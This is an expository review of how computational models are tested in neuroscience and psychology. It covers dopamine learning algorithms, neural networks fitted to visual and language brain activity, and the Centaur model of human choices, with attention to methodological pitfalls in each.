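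The most productive revision of the model came from differences between neurons. The 1997 model uses a single error signal, so every neuron should switch from a dip to a burst at the same size of reward. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons follow a newer algorithm called distributional reinforcement learning, in which units differ in how heavily they weigh positive errors (more reward than predicted) relative to negative ones. Suppose a cue leads equally often to 0 or 10 drops of juice. A unit that weighs both kinds of error equally settles on a prediction of 5. A unit that weighs positive errors three times as heavily settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the unit at 7.5 fires less and the other two fire more. Together, such units carry information about the range of possible rewards, while a single unit at 5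 could not distinguish this gamble from a certain 5 drops.

The proposal implies that neurons that need a larger reward before they burst should also respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones. Dabney and colleagues found this relationship in recordings from mice. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues destroyed dopamine inputs to the striatum and found that cells there lost much of their orderly coding of how variable a reward was but still coded its average. The proposal does not explain responses to movement or novelty.

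### A rival that looks back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed replacing the algorithm. In temporal-difference learning an animal predicts forwards, from the cue to the reward. In their model it looks back from each reward and learns which cues came before it more often than chance would explain. It can then work out the forward prediction by Bayes' rule:

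p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If a tone sounds 20 times and food comes 10 times, always after a tone, then p(cue | reward) is 1. The ratio of food to tones is 10/20, so food follows the tone half the time. In this model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than signaling an error in predicted reward.

Simulations of the retrospective model also reproduce blocking and several other classic results, including the dopamine response to rewards of different size and probability. As in memory research, different models can produce the same results, which weakens the older evidence for temporal-difference learning specifically. Both models are algorithms, so the dispute between them is not about whether the brain computes.

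To distinguish between the models, Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. Under the reward prediction error model, the error should be largest at the start and shrink slightly as the mice get used to the setting. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every animal, as the retrospective model predicted. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that sugar was good.

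In another test, mice received two cues in sequence before a reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Temporal-difference learning implied that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned. The researchers also looked for an error gradually moving back from the reward to the cue and did not find it, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier the same year.

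Defenders of temporal-difference learning can answer many of these results by changing their assumptions about how an animal divides its experience into states, the situations to which it attaches values. Jeong and colleagues tested the usual assumptions but conceded that they could not rule out every alternative. They called such assumptions "currently unfalsifiable" because modellers can choose the states so freely.

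### The tests of 2025 and 2026

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that the retrospective model could fail. Mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards. For some mice the extra rewards came without warning, and for others they followed a second cue. If there are as many extra rewards as original ones, the share of rewards that follow the original cue drops from all to half in both groups. In a model that counts backwards from rewards, the original cue's association with reward should therefore weaken equally in both groups.

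Qian and colleagues found that anticipatory licking and dopamine responses to the original cue both fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but did not change when a cue announced them. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the wait between trials has its own value. Unannounced rewards raise the value of the wait, so the original cue adds less when it arrives. If a cue comes before every reward, an animal that has seen no cue has less reason to expect a reward soon. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the result as reaffirming temporal-difference errors, provided that scientists calculate them from what the animal believes about the task.

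*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the conclusion is premature, because mice may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly equivalent. When a second cue precedes the extra rewards, every reward still follows one of the two cues, and this shared association could protect what the mice learned about the original cue. Extra rewards without a cue would not protect it.

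The strongest new evidence against temporal-difference learning concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Jeong, gave groups of mice identical pairings of a tone and sugar water but varied the interval between pairings from group to group. The last column is the number of trials multiplied by the interval.

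| Interval between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When pairings were 30 to 600 seconds apart, mice needed about an hour and a half of training, regardless of how many pairings it contained. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, emerging after 36 trials at 60 seconds and 3.6 trials at 600. In the worked example above, by contrast, three rewarded trials bring the cue's value to 0.49 whether they are a minute or an hour apart. The retrospective model implies the proportional rule because it updates the association only when a reward comes. To cover the same stretch of the past with fewer updates, it has to make each one larger.

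Burke and colleagues checked other explanations. Mice given six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given fifty, so the number of rewards per day did not explain the slow learning. When only half of the tones led to sugar, mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the 44 predicted from the time between rewards rather than the 91 predicted from the time between tones.

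In the standard algorithm, two signs of learning, the rise at the cue and the dip at a missing reward, grow together. Both are 0.49 on the fourth trial of the worked example. In the mice rewarded half the time, however, the response to the cue emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. Dips may be smaller and harder to detect than bursts, but the cue response was almost fully developed before the dip had reached half its final depth.

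The retrospective model also has difficulties. At one-hour intervals, the proportional rule implies that mice should learn in 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6. Neither side has a settled account of how learning becomes behaviour. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) presents evidence that licking follows the dopamine signal more closely than learned value. Yet two of Burke's mice developed a dopamine response to the tone but never showed that they had learned to lick in response to it.

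Unexpected rewards excite many dopamine neurons more than expected ones do, and activating these cells can make an animal learn about a cue it would otherwise ignore. Both models are consistent with these findings, which deserve more confidence than the particular equation, with its step-by-step values and fixed learning rate. The evidence for that equation is now much weaker than it looked in 2013.

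### When a repair is progress

Scientists do not have to abandon a model whenever a prediction fails. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging a series of changes to a model by whether they lead to new predictions, some of which come true. He called such a series progressive, and one that only explains failures already known degenerating. Both of Le Verrier's unseen planets were reasonable proposals, although only Neptune existed, because astronomers could use them to decide where to look.

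Distributional learning does well by this standard, since it linked two properties of neurons that the original model gave no reason to connect. A second repair has so far done badly. Burke and colleagues let the learning rate in a temporal-difference model grow with the time between rewards. This lowered the model's score from 445.5 to 352.7, close to the retrospective model's 347.2, on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity (lower is better). But they had taken the scaling rule from the rival theory, and they called the change "ad hoc" because nothing in temporal-difference learning leads to it. The same change would count as progress if someone derived the rule from the algorithm and predicted the interval at which it breaks down.

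Assumptions about states are harder to judge, because a modeller can choose them after seeing the dopamine recordings. Qian and colleagues reduced this freedom by using temporal-difference errors to train artificial neural networks to learn their own states. The networks learned states much like those in the researchers' best hand-built model.

The defence of the retrospective model must meet the same standard. If mice protect the original cue because they confuse it with the second one, the protection should shrink when the cues are as different as a smell and a sound. Experimenters could measure the confusion separately by testing how readily mice apply something newly learned about one cue to the other.

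Tracing the wiring also limits what modellers can assume. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the inputs to dopamine neurons already carried the change in predicted reward, but they did not know which cells calculated it. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes mouse experiments from the laboratory of Naoshige Uchida, one of Qian's co-authors, that trace the calculation to a circuit of two cell types. In that account, dopamine neurons compute the error from the signals of one class of cell in the striatum. If that is right, supporters of the retrospective model will need to show how the same connections could produce the quantity they think dopamine represents.

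## Neural networks that predict activity in visual and language areas

The reward prediction error is one quantity in a short equation, and researchers compared it with the firing of one small group of cells. Nobody has an equation like that for vision. Since 2014 the best predictions of activity in the higher visual areas have come from artificial neural networks, many of which engineers built to name the objects in photographs. Such a network is a black-box model because it may contain millions of parameters that it learned in training and that no theory interprets. Supporters of these models take their accuracy as evidence that they work somewhat like the brain. The main problem for this view is that networks with very different designs often predict brain activity about equally well.

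Most of this research concerns the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges. V4 lies midway along the chain, and inferior temporal (IT) cortex is at the end. Some IT cells respond mainly to faces or to chairs, even when the object's position and size change.

### From photographs to a score

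The usual method has five steps:

1. Engineers train a network on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph.
2. Researchers show a new set of images to the network and to an animal or person, and record the activity of the network's units and of the brain.
3. For each recorded brain site, they fit a linear map, which predicts the site's response from a weighted sum of the units' activities.
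4. They use the map to predict the site's responses to images they held out of the fitting.
5. They divide the score by the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given how much the site's responses vary when the same image appears again.

If f₁ to f_p are the activities of p units, the linear map is

predicted response = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_p f_p + b

There can be more weights than images, in which case many sets of weights would fit the known responses perfectly. Researchers therefore usually choose the weights that minimise

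sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

The second term discourages large weights, and cross-validation on the fitting images determines how strongly.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the variance in a site's recorded responses comes from differences between images and the other 40 per cent is random. Even a perfect model could account for only 60 per cent, which is the noise ceiling. A model that accounts for 30 per cent therefore explains half of the explainable variance. Some researchers instead report correlations, which are the square roots of these shares. The same model then has a correlation of 0.55 against a ceiling of 0.77, so its corrected score is 0.71 instead of 50 per cent, although its performance is the same.

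*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made this approach prominent. Yamins and colleagues showed two macaque monkeys 5,760 images of objects in varied positions and sizes against unrelated backgrounds, and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They also ran thousands of small networks on the same images. The networks that recognised objects better tended to predict IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among those selected for recognition. They then built a larger network that matched human performance on a range of recognition tasks. Its top layer accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

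The layer below the top predicted V4 best, accounting for 51.7 per cent. This match between a middle layer and a middle area is better evidence of a shared organisation than either percentage alone. Every layer had the same kind of linear map, so the map's flexibility does not explain the match. A hypothetical model based only on each object's category predicted IT less well than the network did and hardly predicted V4 at all, so the network had captured more than the categories.

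Martin Schrimpf, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned such comparisons into a public benchmark called Brain-Score. MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page describes it as an open platform where researchers upload models of vision or language and compare them with brain recordings and human choices from dozens of experiments.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) evaluated more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings. The middle column below shows the corrected correlations for linear maps from a trained network, as given on the project page, *scaling brain models* (2026). The square of each correlation is roughly the share of the explainable variance that the map predicts.

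| Recording | Corrected correlation | Approximate share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in macaque visual cortex | 0.80 | 64% |
| Brain scans (fMRI), natural scenes | 0.69 | 48% |
| Brain scans (fMRI), single objects | 0.46 | 21% |
| Magnetic fields outside the head (MEG) | 0.45 | 21% |
| Voltages on the scalp (EEG), two data sets | 0.25 and 0.45 | 6% and 20% |

Scores rose as networks got larger and trained on more images, but then levelled off, and networks of different designs ended up with similar scores. Training one network on brain recordings as well as photographs raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535. The largest and most reliable gains came from fitting the linear map to more pairs of images and brain responses. A high score therefore partly reflects how much data the researchers had for the fitting. The rise from 48.5 per cent in 2014 to about 64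 per cent cannot be attributed to better networks alone, because the newer macaque data set also has about four times as many images and covers other areas.

### Can the method find the right network?

A linear map can completely hide a difference between two networks. Suppose one network has two units with activities f₁ and f₂, and another has units g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₁ − f₂. If a brain cell's response is 3f₁ + f₂, then 2g₁ + g₂ from the second network equals that response for every image. The fitting step itself makes the second network mimic the first, so testing on held-out images cannot distinguish them. Real networks are not perfect mixtures of one another, so how often the method picks the wrong one is an empirical question.

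Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this using model recovery. The researcher generates artificial data from a known model, analyses the data as if they came from an experiment, and checks whether the analysis identifies the model that produced them. They used human choices rather than brain recordings because realistic noise is easier to simulate for choices. They drew on 4.7 million answers from people who picked the odd one out of three photographs, taken from a set of 1,854.

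For each of 20 networks, they fitted a linear transformation that brought its responses to the photographs as close as possible to the human choices. The transformed responses give a similarity S for each pair of photographs, and the probability of choosing photograph a as the odd one out is

P(a) = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T))

If the similarity between a cat and a dog is 2, and the similarity of each to a car is 0.5, the simulated person picks the car as the odd one out 69 per cent of the time when T is 1 and 91 per cent when T is 0.5. Avitan and Golan needed the simulated people to be as inconsistent as real ones, so they adjusted T for each network until its answers were as predictable as those of 30 people who had judged the same 1,000 sets of three. An individual in that group agreed with the majority of the others 67.8 per cent of the time.

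Each network then served in turn as the simulated person. All 20 networks, including the one that had produced the answers, were fitted afresh to part of the artificial data and ranked by how well they predicted answers about new photographs. If the method worked perfectly, the source network would always come first, and random guessing would pick it 5 per cent of the time. With a few thousand answers, it came first less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment, it came first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million answers, it came first less than 80 per cent of the time.

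Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. With ten more networks in the comparison, the success rate levelled off near 70 per cent. The method did little better at the easier task of identifying the kind of training behind the answers (labelled photographs, unlabelled photographs, or photographs with text), succeeding 73.7 per cent of the time.

The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was often the best predictor of data generated by other networks. For four of the 20 networks, more than one other network, on average, predicted their data better than they did. The linear transformation moved all the networks towards the same human-like arrangement of the photographs, and the networks it had to move furthest were the hardest to identify from their data. A stricter transformation made the networks easier to tell apart but worse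 at predicting human choices. With the most flexible transformation, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human data, and none was significantly better than the rest.

Avitan and Golan acknowledge that the 80 per cent figure does not carry over to brain recordings. A recording gives many continuous measurements for each image, while an odd-one-out trial gives one choice among three. In earlier simulations, published in 2023, Yena Han and colleagues used noiseless network activity in place of brain recordings, and regression identified most but not all of the networks correctly. But the new test was easier than brain research in one way, because the true model was always among the candidates. In brain research it almost certainly is not, so the winner is at most the closest of the available networks. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images for which the networks'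 predictions differ.

### The same score, but different relations between areas

Brain researchers had their own evidence of the problem by 2021. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues reported that diverse networks all predicted activity in this brain area well after training and fitting. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, looked for a test that would tell such networks apart. They compared 47 networks with each person's visual areas, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

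For comparison, they also predicted each person's brain activity from another person's. With linear maps, the best networks matched or exceeded this brain-to-brain score in almost every area. But a network can match the score without capturing everything in the brain, because noise in the scan used for prediction lowers the score, and a network's activity contains no measurement noise. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the scans of the other nine people to predict the tenth, the brain-to-brain score was substantially higher.

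Höfling and colleagues' new test examines the relations between brain areas. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well but predicts areas that do different work less well. A network layer that predicted V1 and the higher areas equally well would get a good score for V1 without behaving like V1. The researchers therefore measured how well each brain area in one person predicted every area in another. These patterns were very stable from person to person, and the researchers then compared them with the patterns produced by network layers.

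No network reproduced the patterns as well as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video, had the highest ordinary scores but did poorly on this test in most areas. The main version of the test used a stricter comparison than linear fitting, with no weights to adjust. For every pair of videos, it measured how much the two responses differed in the brain and how much they differed in the network, then checked whether these differences agreed. Under this comparison, the networks' ordinary scores also fell short of the brain-to-brain reference.

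Other tests have found differences despite similar scores. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used IT activity in macaques to predict the activity of a network's units, the reverse of the usual test. One monkey's IT predicts another's about as well in either direction. But networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict, so they had features with no apparent counterpart in the brain. Testing only from network to brain cannot detect these features, because the linear map gives small weights to units that don't help predict IT activity.

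Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs several times. They identified the patterns of activity that recurred reliably in each brain area and checked which of them each network predicted. In some cases a trained network and an untrained one with random weights had nearly the same accuracy but predicted different patterns. Similarly, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that units that prefer one category are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in their apparent counterparts, the brain regions that prefer faces, bodies or places.

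Networks and brains may respond similarly partly because they deal with the same visual world. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) compared 162 networks and found that those whose internal dimensions recur in many other networks also predict activity in macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. Any system that learns to sort photographs may come to distinguish animals from furniture, whatever steps it uses. If so, a moderate prediction score is evidence that a network and a brain have picked up the same regularities, but weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

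Höfling and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish tools from models. A network with a high score may be adequate for predicting brain responses, but the claim that it computes as the brain does needs further evidence, including causal tests.

### Images made to order and a model of mouse cortex

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to control brain activity. They fitted a linear map from the network to sites in macaque V4 using natural images, then used a program to alter the pixels of new images until the network predicted the strongest possible response at a chosen site. When they showed these images to the monkeys, many sites fired faster than they had for any natural image. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping others quiet, and partly succeeded.

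This is much harder than predicting responses to more photographs, because the program searches for images unlike any in the network's training set and would exploit any error in the network's predictions. A model that had only learned which features often occur together in photographs would probably fail. But the experimenters changed only what the monkeys saw, not the brain itself. Two mechanisms that respond the same way to every image would lead to the same generated images, so the result supports the network's account of what V4 cells respond to more than its account of how those responses arise. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses the same kind of loop in mouse V1, where researchers recorded responses to 5,100 photographs, trained a network on them, and showed the images it generated to the same cells.

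In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on brain activity, instead of training it on photographs and fitting it to a brain afterwards. Its shared core learned from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice that watched more than 900 minutes of natural video. The researchers then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice. These parts correct for the direction of the mouse's gaze, account for its running and pupil size, and connect the core to individual neurons.

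The model was trained only on natural video, but it also predicted responses well to still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise. For the striped patches, it needed only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching video to reach a corrected correlation above 0.55, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. Many V1 neurons respond best to edges at one angle. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the model's predicted angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

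They also applied it to a mouse in which other researchers had recorded from more than 70,000 neurons and then imaged the brain tissue with an electron microscope. In the model, 512 weights connect the core to each neuron. The weights predicted which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent for guessing, and which of 11 cell types it was with 32 per cent accuracy, against 9 per cent. Cell types lie at different depths, and depth affects recording quality, but the weights still improved the prediction of cell type when the researchers took depth into account. In a companion study, the weights helped to predict which neurons were connected, even after accounting for how close together the neurons were.

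The network had no anatomical data, so these results are a success with a new kind of observation, but they do not show that it contains a model of the anatomy. If cells of different types respond differently to video, any accurate summary of their responses will carry some information about their type. Serre and Pavlick accept that the weights partly agree with the anatomy but say that this does not reveal how the circuits compute.

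In January 2026 Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, tested the model's units as a physiologist tests cells. They showed it drifting stripes and flowing patterns and compared its units with recordings from the mouse retina and V1. Many units in the early layers stayed active whatever the pattern or direction, and have no counterpart in the retina. The middle stage, where activity feeds back on itself over time, was the most similar to the brain. The stage that connects the core to individual neurons achieved its accuracy by mixing many specialised features, which Bertram and colleagues consider biologically implausible. They call the network only a "partial digital twin". So a model can predict responses to new kinds of image while producing them in a partly different way from the brain, and researchers had to examine its internal units to discover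 this.

### Language areas

Researchers apply the same method to the brain areas that respond to language. They give a language model the sentences that people read or heard, then fit a linear map from the model's activity to recordings of the people's brain activity. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models and reported that the best model accounted for nearly all of the explainable variance in some data sets. This seemed to support the idea that the human language system, like the models, works by predicting the next word.

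In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the data behind these scores. Brain signals change slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other. If researchers assign sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, neighbours in time end up on both sides. The test set is then not independent of the fitting set, and a model can score well just by identifying the neighbours. A trivial feature that did this outperformed the language models. When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together, sentence length and position in the passage explained everything that untrained language models had predicted in one widely used data set. For trained models, these two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, and a small part depended on context.

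*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a much stricter test, and none of its 146 comparisons passed. To pass, a language model had to outperform control features such as shifted or scrambled copies of its own activity, reproduce relations between brain areas, lose accuracy in the right places when a component was removed, and approach the level of agreement between brain recordings. Controls explained every apparent match. The tests were capable of a positive result, since they detected a signal that Jia had planted in artificial data and similarities between repeated recordings of the same brains.

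Jia says that this is not a general verdict on language models, and the low scores are a reason to agree. The model's predictions correlated positively with the brain data in only 35 of the 414 comparisons of predictive accuracy, and models with such low scores had little chance of beating the controls. The study therefore shows how easily weak scores can mislead, but it does not test whether a model with a strong score would beat the same controls.

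An experiment similar to the one in V4 has also succeeded with language models. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues fitted a map from a GPT model to brain scans of people reading sentences, then used it to select new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the language areas. The sentences had these effects in new participants. As in V4, this result supports the model's account of what the areas respond to more than any account of how they produce those responses.

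### Do these networks explain vision?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, published online in December 2022, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that predicting brain activity well on photographs is poor evidence that a network and the brain share a mechanism, because features occur together in photographs. A photographed cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that responds only to fur can predict the activity of a brain cell that responds only to shape. Experimenters can separate the two features by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. Most people still see a cat, while many networks trained on photographs classify it as an elephant.

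Bowers and colleagues also claimed that these networks account for almost none of the findings of experimental psychology, where researchers vary one factor at a time to test a hypothesis. They wanted modellers to explain such experiments instead of competing for the highest benchmark score.

The journal published many replies alongside the paper. In one, Tal Golan (who later ran the model recovery study with Itamar Avitan) and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. Finding that a network relies on texture refutes only the hypothesis that network expresses, and a modeller can train another on images that make texture useless. DiCarlo, Yamins and others replied that a theory of vision has to work on actual images, which few theories in psychology do, and that critics should turn their experiments into shared tests for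 every model.

Both replies have merit, but each has a problem. If networks are only a language, one network's success does not support networks in general, just as its failure does not count against them. And when an experiment is turned into a benchmark, a good score may not mean what the experiment was designed to show. In August 2026, Marin Dujmović, one of Bowers's co-authors, presented a study with colleagues on Gestalt perception, the way people see separate parts as a whole. According to the study's title, as listed by MIT Quest, networks that do well on a Gestalt test from Brain-Score "do not support human-like Gestalt processing".

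Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins offered a more general defence in two 2024 papers. They accept Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model must map onto the mechanism, but point out that no two brains match cell for cell either. Neuroscientists already treat groups of cells in different animals as equivalent when one group can stand in for another after a suitable transformation. If the same transformations that map brains onto one another also map a network onto brains, Cao and Yamins count the network as a model of the mechanism at an abstract level. The network leaves out ion channels, just as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations leave out the structure of the channel proteins.

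They add a reason to expect such matches, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that can both do a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. The principle is plausible, but nobody knows how hard a task must be to leave only one solution. Höfling and colleagues cite recent evidence that better performance on vision tasks no longer makes networks more similar to the brain, which suggests that the networks solve these tasks differently.

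Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, put the proposal into practice in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025). They began with copies of one network that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. A linear map predicted the activity of one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because each unit's last step applies a nonlinear function to its total input. When the researchers inverted this function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the function, they predicted the other copy's activity better and also distinguished its layers better.

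They conclude from this and from recordings of mice and people that accurate prediction need not make it harder to identify the mechanism. This partly answers the worry raised by model recovery, where more flexible maps improved prediction but worsened identification, because a map of the right form can improve both. It does not show that current networks meet Cao and Yamins's standard, which requires a network both to predict brain activity and to be predictable from it. Brain activity predicted the networks that Muzellec and Kar tested poorly.

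Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, is also concerned that more accurate models may be harder to understand. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021) compares older models of the brain's motor and visual areas with neural networks that predict the same activity better. Scientists could follow how the older models worked and use them to reason about new cases, but could not do this with the networks. Chirimuuta argues that there is a trade-off between accuracy and understanding, because a simple model's distortions are part of what makes it understandable, and each step towards accuracy removes some of its simplicity. A better way of mapping networks to brains would not remove this trade-off, since a network could match the brain's mechanism exactly and still be as hard to understand as the brain.

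The trade-off may be less strict if researchers can simplify a network after training it. Cowley and colleagues (2023) raised the same concern, that they might merely have replaced a complicated system in the brain with another in a computer. They trained a large set of networks that predicted activity in macaque V4 about 50 per cent more accurately than earlier ones, then compressed it into separate models of single neurons with thousands of times fewer parameters and almost no loss of accuracy. One of these models was small enough for them to trace, step by step, how a cell that prefers dots could come to ignore other shapes. Physiologists can test this hypothesized mechanism by silencing the inputs that the cell needs according to the model.

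## Centaur: a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. It covers dozens of kinds of task, while most earlier models of behaviour cover only one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reported in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* that it predicted better than almost all the specialised models they compared it with. Centaur reads a description of an experiment and predicts a person's next answer directly, so it doesn't need a linear map, as the networks that predict brain activity do. But it is a black box with 70 billion parameters, and critics doubt that it explains how people choose. Some doubt that it even takes the task into account.

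### Ten million choices as text

Binz and colleagues collected the data from 160 published experiments and rewrote each person's session as text. In one experiment, the text begins with instructions to learn which trees grow best in two gardens, then describes each tree the person saw, the key they pressed and the points that followed. Other experiments involve slot machines with unknown payouts, risky gambles, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

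The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, called adapters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They then trained the adapters to predict the next word in each text, counting only the errors on words that recorded a person's choice. This pushed the model towards the answers people gave, even when those answers were wrong. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

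### The score and the results

Before each choice, the model gives a probability to every possible answer. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. Lower scores are better. Suppose a person presses one of two keys three times, and the model gave the chosen keys probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4:

−(ln 0.8 + ln 0.7 + ln 0.4) / 3 = (0.22 + 0.36 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.50

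A model that assigned a probability of 0.5 to every choice would score 0.69. The third choice adds the most to the score because the penalty grows steeply as the probability falls. Raising e to the negative of the score converts it back to a typical probability, here e^(−0.50), or 0.61.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10 per cent. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

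| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur gave the chosen answer a typical probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Over 100 choices, this difference makes the observed sequence more than 100,000 times as probable under Centaur as under the specialised models. The researchers had implemented specialised models for some of the experiments, and Centaur beat them in all but one of those experiments.

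The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur reads a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can adjust to someone who is unusually cautious or quick to switch. For new tasks, the researchers took the specialised model's parameters from the most similar familiar experiment. This worked badly in a task with three slot machines, where the specialised model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

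The familiar task in the second row is the two-step task. A person picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other, and then looks for treasure on the planet. Suppose a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who repeats choices that led to treasure will pick the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 contains the spaceships but no carpets, so Centaur could not have matched the wording to texts it was trained on.

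Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to predict how long people took to answer, assuming that people are slower when Centaur's predictions of their answers are less certain. Together with adjustments for differences between people, Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 per cent for the specialised models. Response times are a new kind of observation for the model, but any model that better predicts which choices are difficult would be expected to do better here, whatever its mechanism.

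The researchers fitted linear maps from the model to fMRI scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and Centaur predicted the scans better than Llama did. In a second data set, from five people reading sentences, the training raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the difference was not significant in any single layer. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) think the first result shows only that Centaur holds slightly more information about the task, as would any system that predicts people's behaviour in it. The result is therefore weak evidence that Centaur and the brain choose in the same way.

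Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", and call it a foundation model of human cognition. They describe it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say the next step is to translate the model into one. According to Orr and colleagues, the 2024 preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*, went further and presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition. Some outside experts were impressed, including Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, who said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that no earlier model could do all these tasks the way a human subject does.

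### Predictions without the task

People often repeat their last answer or alternate between two answers, so a model can predict many choices from earlier choices alone. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested how much Centaur relies on such habits. In some experiments, Centaur still beat specialised models when given only past choices, with no description of the task. In others, it did worse than the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the past choices.

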